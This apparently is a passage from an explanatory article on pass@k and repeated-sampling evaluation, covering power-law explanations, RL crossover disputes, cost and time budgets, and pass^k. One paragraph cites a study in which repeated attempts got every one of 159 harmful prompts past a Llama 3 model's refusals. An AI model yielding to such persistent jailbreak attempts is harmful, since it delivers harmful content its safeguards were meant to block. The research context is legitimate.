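*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how far such curves keep rising on five sets of problems: two of maths word problems, one of formal proofs, one of competitive programming and one of real software faults (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long session of reading and editing code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250.

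DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the software faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Weak models sometimes improved even more. The very small Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on one of the maths sets. But none of the Pythia models solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

### Why the average improves so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that −log(pass@k) often falls roughly as a power of k. Once few problems remain unsolved, −log(pass@k) almost equals the unsolved fraction, so that fraction also falls roughly as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is puzzling, because the chance of failing any one problem k times in a row falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance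 of solving the problem in one attempt.

Their explanation is that a few problems with tiny success rates slow down the average. A beta distribution of success rates shows how this works. Its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1),

where α controls how many problems have success rates near zero. The smaller α is, the more there are. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the second exponent by k, so the average chance of failure is

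B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to 1. Written with the gamma function Γ, an extension of the factorial, this equals

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k)].

The first bracket doesn't depend on k. For large k, the second is approximately k^(−α), so the unsolved fraction falls as k^(−α).

In the mixed model, α = β = 1 and the unsolved fraction after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so halving it takes about twice as many attempts. With α = β = 0.5, the single-attempt average is still 50%, but more problems are nearly impossible or nearly certain. In this case, 17.6% of problems remain unsolved after ten attempts and 1.8% after 1,000, and each halving takes four times as many attempts.

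The result can also hold for distributions other than the beta. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the unsolved fraction falls as k^(−b) if and only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1). After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with success rates of around 1/k or less, so the curve depends on how many such problems there are.

This also explains why, in an experiment on getting chatbots to answer 159 harmful prompts, the average success rate against one Llama 3 model rose faster with more attempts than any power law predicts. Every prompt worked on that model within the allowed number of attempts, so no group of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average's rise.

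On a real benchmark, a power law can't continue forever. If every problem is solvable, eventually only the hardest is likely to remain unsolved, and the decline becomes exponential again. If some are impossible for the model, the curve levels off. Extrapolating far beyond the recorded attempts is therefore risky, because the result depends mostly on success rates too small to measure.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

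Crossing pass@k curves have become evidence in a dispute about reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained this way with the base models they started from. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

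Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes models find known solutions more reliably but doesn't teach them to solve new problems. Because a model given so many attempts could guess some answers correctly, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base model had solved in one problem set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests whether such crossings could be due to chance. It takes the difference between the two curves on the same problems and puts a confidence band around it that covers all values of k at once. A crossing counts only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with common limits on answer length, one narrowly passed, and none did after correction for multiple tests.

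Some crossings are real, however. With a limit of 32,000 tokens per answer and 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models passed the test:

| Trained model | Lead over base at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | First falls behind at k between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | 12 and 63 |

Two larger models, with 7 billion parameters, showed no clear loss. The length limit matters because base models tend to write longer answers. On an earlier set of problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR's base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR. The curves for these problems didn't cross at that limit but did cross at 32,000 tokens.

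Yang traces the losses to a small minority of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Success rates collapsed in this way on about 2–3% of the problems the base model could solve, with the trained model repeating the same wrong answer. Many other hard problems became easier, so the claim that training only sharpens existing abilities is too simple.

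Testing more problems is a better way to settle such disputes than making more attempts on each. For one comparison, Yang calculates that about a million answers would give an 88% chance of detecting the loss if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% if spread over 1,000.

The curves can also cross in the opposite direction. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that use tools. In one category of task, the base model led 36.3% to 33.5% at k = 1, but the trained model overtook it near k = 4 and led 81% to 77% at k = 64.

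### Hours, tokens and dollars

Counting attempts treats a cheap attempt and an expensive one as equal. Brown and colleagues also compared three models on SWE-bench Lite by price:

| Model | Attempts per problem | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three on a single attempt, but five attempts with it solved the most problems for the least money.

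The same question arises when a user can choose between one long agent run and many short attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares them by −log(chance of failure) per dollar. For independent attempts at one problem, this figure doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a short attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 10% of the time. Ten of them cost a dollar and give a 65% chance of success, so they are better value than a one-dollar agent run that succeeds 40% of the time. Long runs can become expensive because the agent processes a longer history at each step.

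For agents that work for hours, elapsed time is a natural budget. In *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents write code to make simulated robots solve physical puzzles. With full access to the simulator, GPT-6 Astra solved 46% of its trials within one hour, 68% within two and 86% by the limit of just over three, so a one-hour test would have missed almost half of its successes.

A shorter limit can also change the ranking. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) gave 15 models three hours for each of 77 computer tasks. GPT-6 Astra led with 36 successes, 34 of them in the first hour. But with a one-hour limit, hy4 would have ranked ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro thirteenth instead of eighth. Li and several colleagues work at Tencent, which develops hy4, so the choice of limit deserves some attention.

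The same results look different when plotted against the agent's steps. Hy4 needed a median of 58 steps per solved task, fewer than the 68 of second-placed GPT-5.6 Sol, but each of its steps took 141 seconds. MiniMax M3 needed 218 steps, at 23 seconds per step. These medians cover different sets of solved tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Limits on tokens can reverse rankings too. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four models with seven limits on answer length. These were the leaders on school maths problems (GSM8K) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA):

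| Token limit | Leader on GSM8K | Leader on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% |
| 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% |
| 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

Some of these leads are too small to be significant, including the last one on GPQA, but the change of leader on GSM8K is clear. The results aren't true ECDFs, because each limit had its own run and a model could fail a problem it had solved under a lower limit. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute such failures to overthinking, which is doubtful for answers the model had already finished. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a higher limit should have left a finished answer unchanged unless the model's input included the limit. Small irregularities in the computation may be the cause.

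Models also differ in price. Claude Fable 5's tokens are expensive, so a dollar buys very few. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), it scored 11.8% with a limit of $1 per task and 55.2% with a limit of $50.

### Finding the correct answer among the attempts

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if the user couldn't tell which one. Automatic tests or a proof checker can identify a correct attempt, but many tasks have neither. With 100 attempts per problem, a version of Codex with extra training passed the tests at least once on 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%.

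More attempts can widen this gap. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems from 100 to 10,000, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried choosing the most common answer, or the one a separate model scored highest, but the largest improvement was from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote will not select a correct answer that appears in only a few attempts in a thousand.

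Automatic tests also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results on the same code. With hundreds of attempts, wrong solutions have many chances to pass by luck.

Feedback during a run raises the same issue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit as many answers as they liked within a large token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they weren't. Both gains count a question as solved if any submission was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Such curves show what a model can produce, which may be much more than a user without an answer key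 can obtain.

### When every attempt has to succeed

A customer-service agent that handles a request correctly once in ten attempts is of little use, however high its pass@10. *τ-bench* (2024) therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. For a task with success probability p, that chance is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from n attempts with c successes is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With four successes in ten attempts and k = 2, the estimate is 6/45, or 13%, compared with 67% for pass@2. Pass^k is also one minus the ECDF of the number of attempts up to and including the first *failure*.

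The two measures order the three models with a 50% average in opposite ways:

| | Pass@10 | Pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Coin-flip | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Mixed | 90.9% | 9.1% |

*Bank-World* (2026) tested a Gemini model and a Claude Opus model with eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once and Opus solved 17, so Gemini led on pass@8 by 76% to 68%. But Opus solved six tasks in all eight attempts and Gemini solved none that reliably, so Opus led on pass^8 by 24% to 0%. Gemini's two-task lead could easily be chance, while Opus's six-task lead is stronger evidence of a real difference. Pass^8 should matter more to a bank that can't check each result before acting on it.
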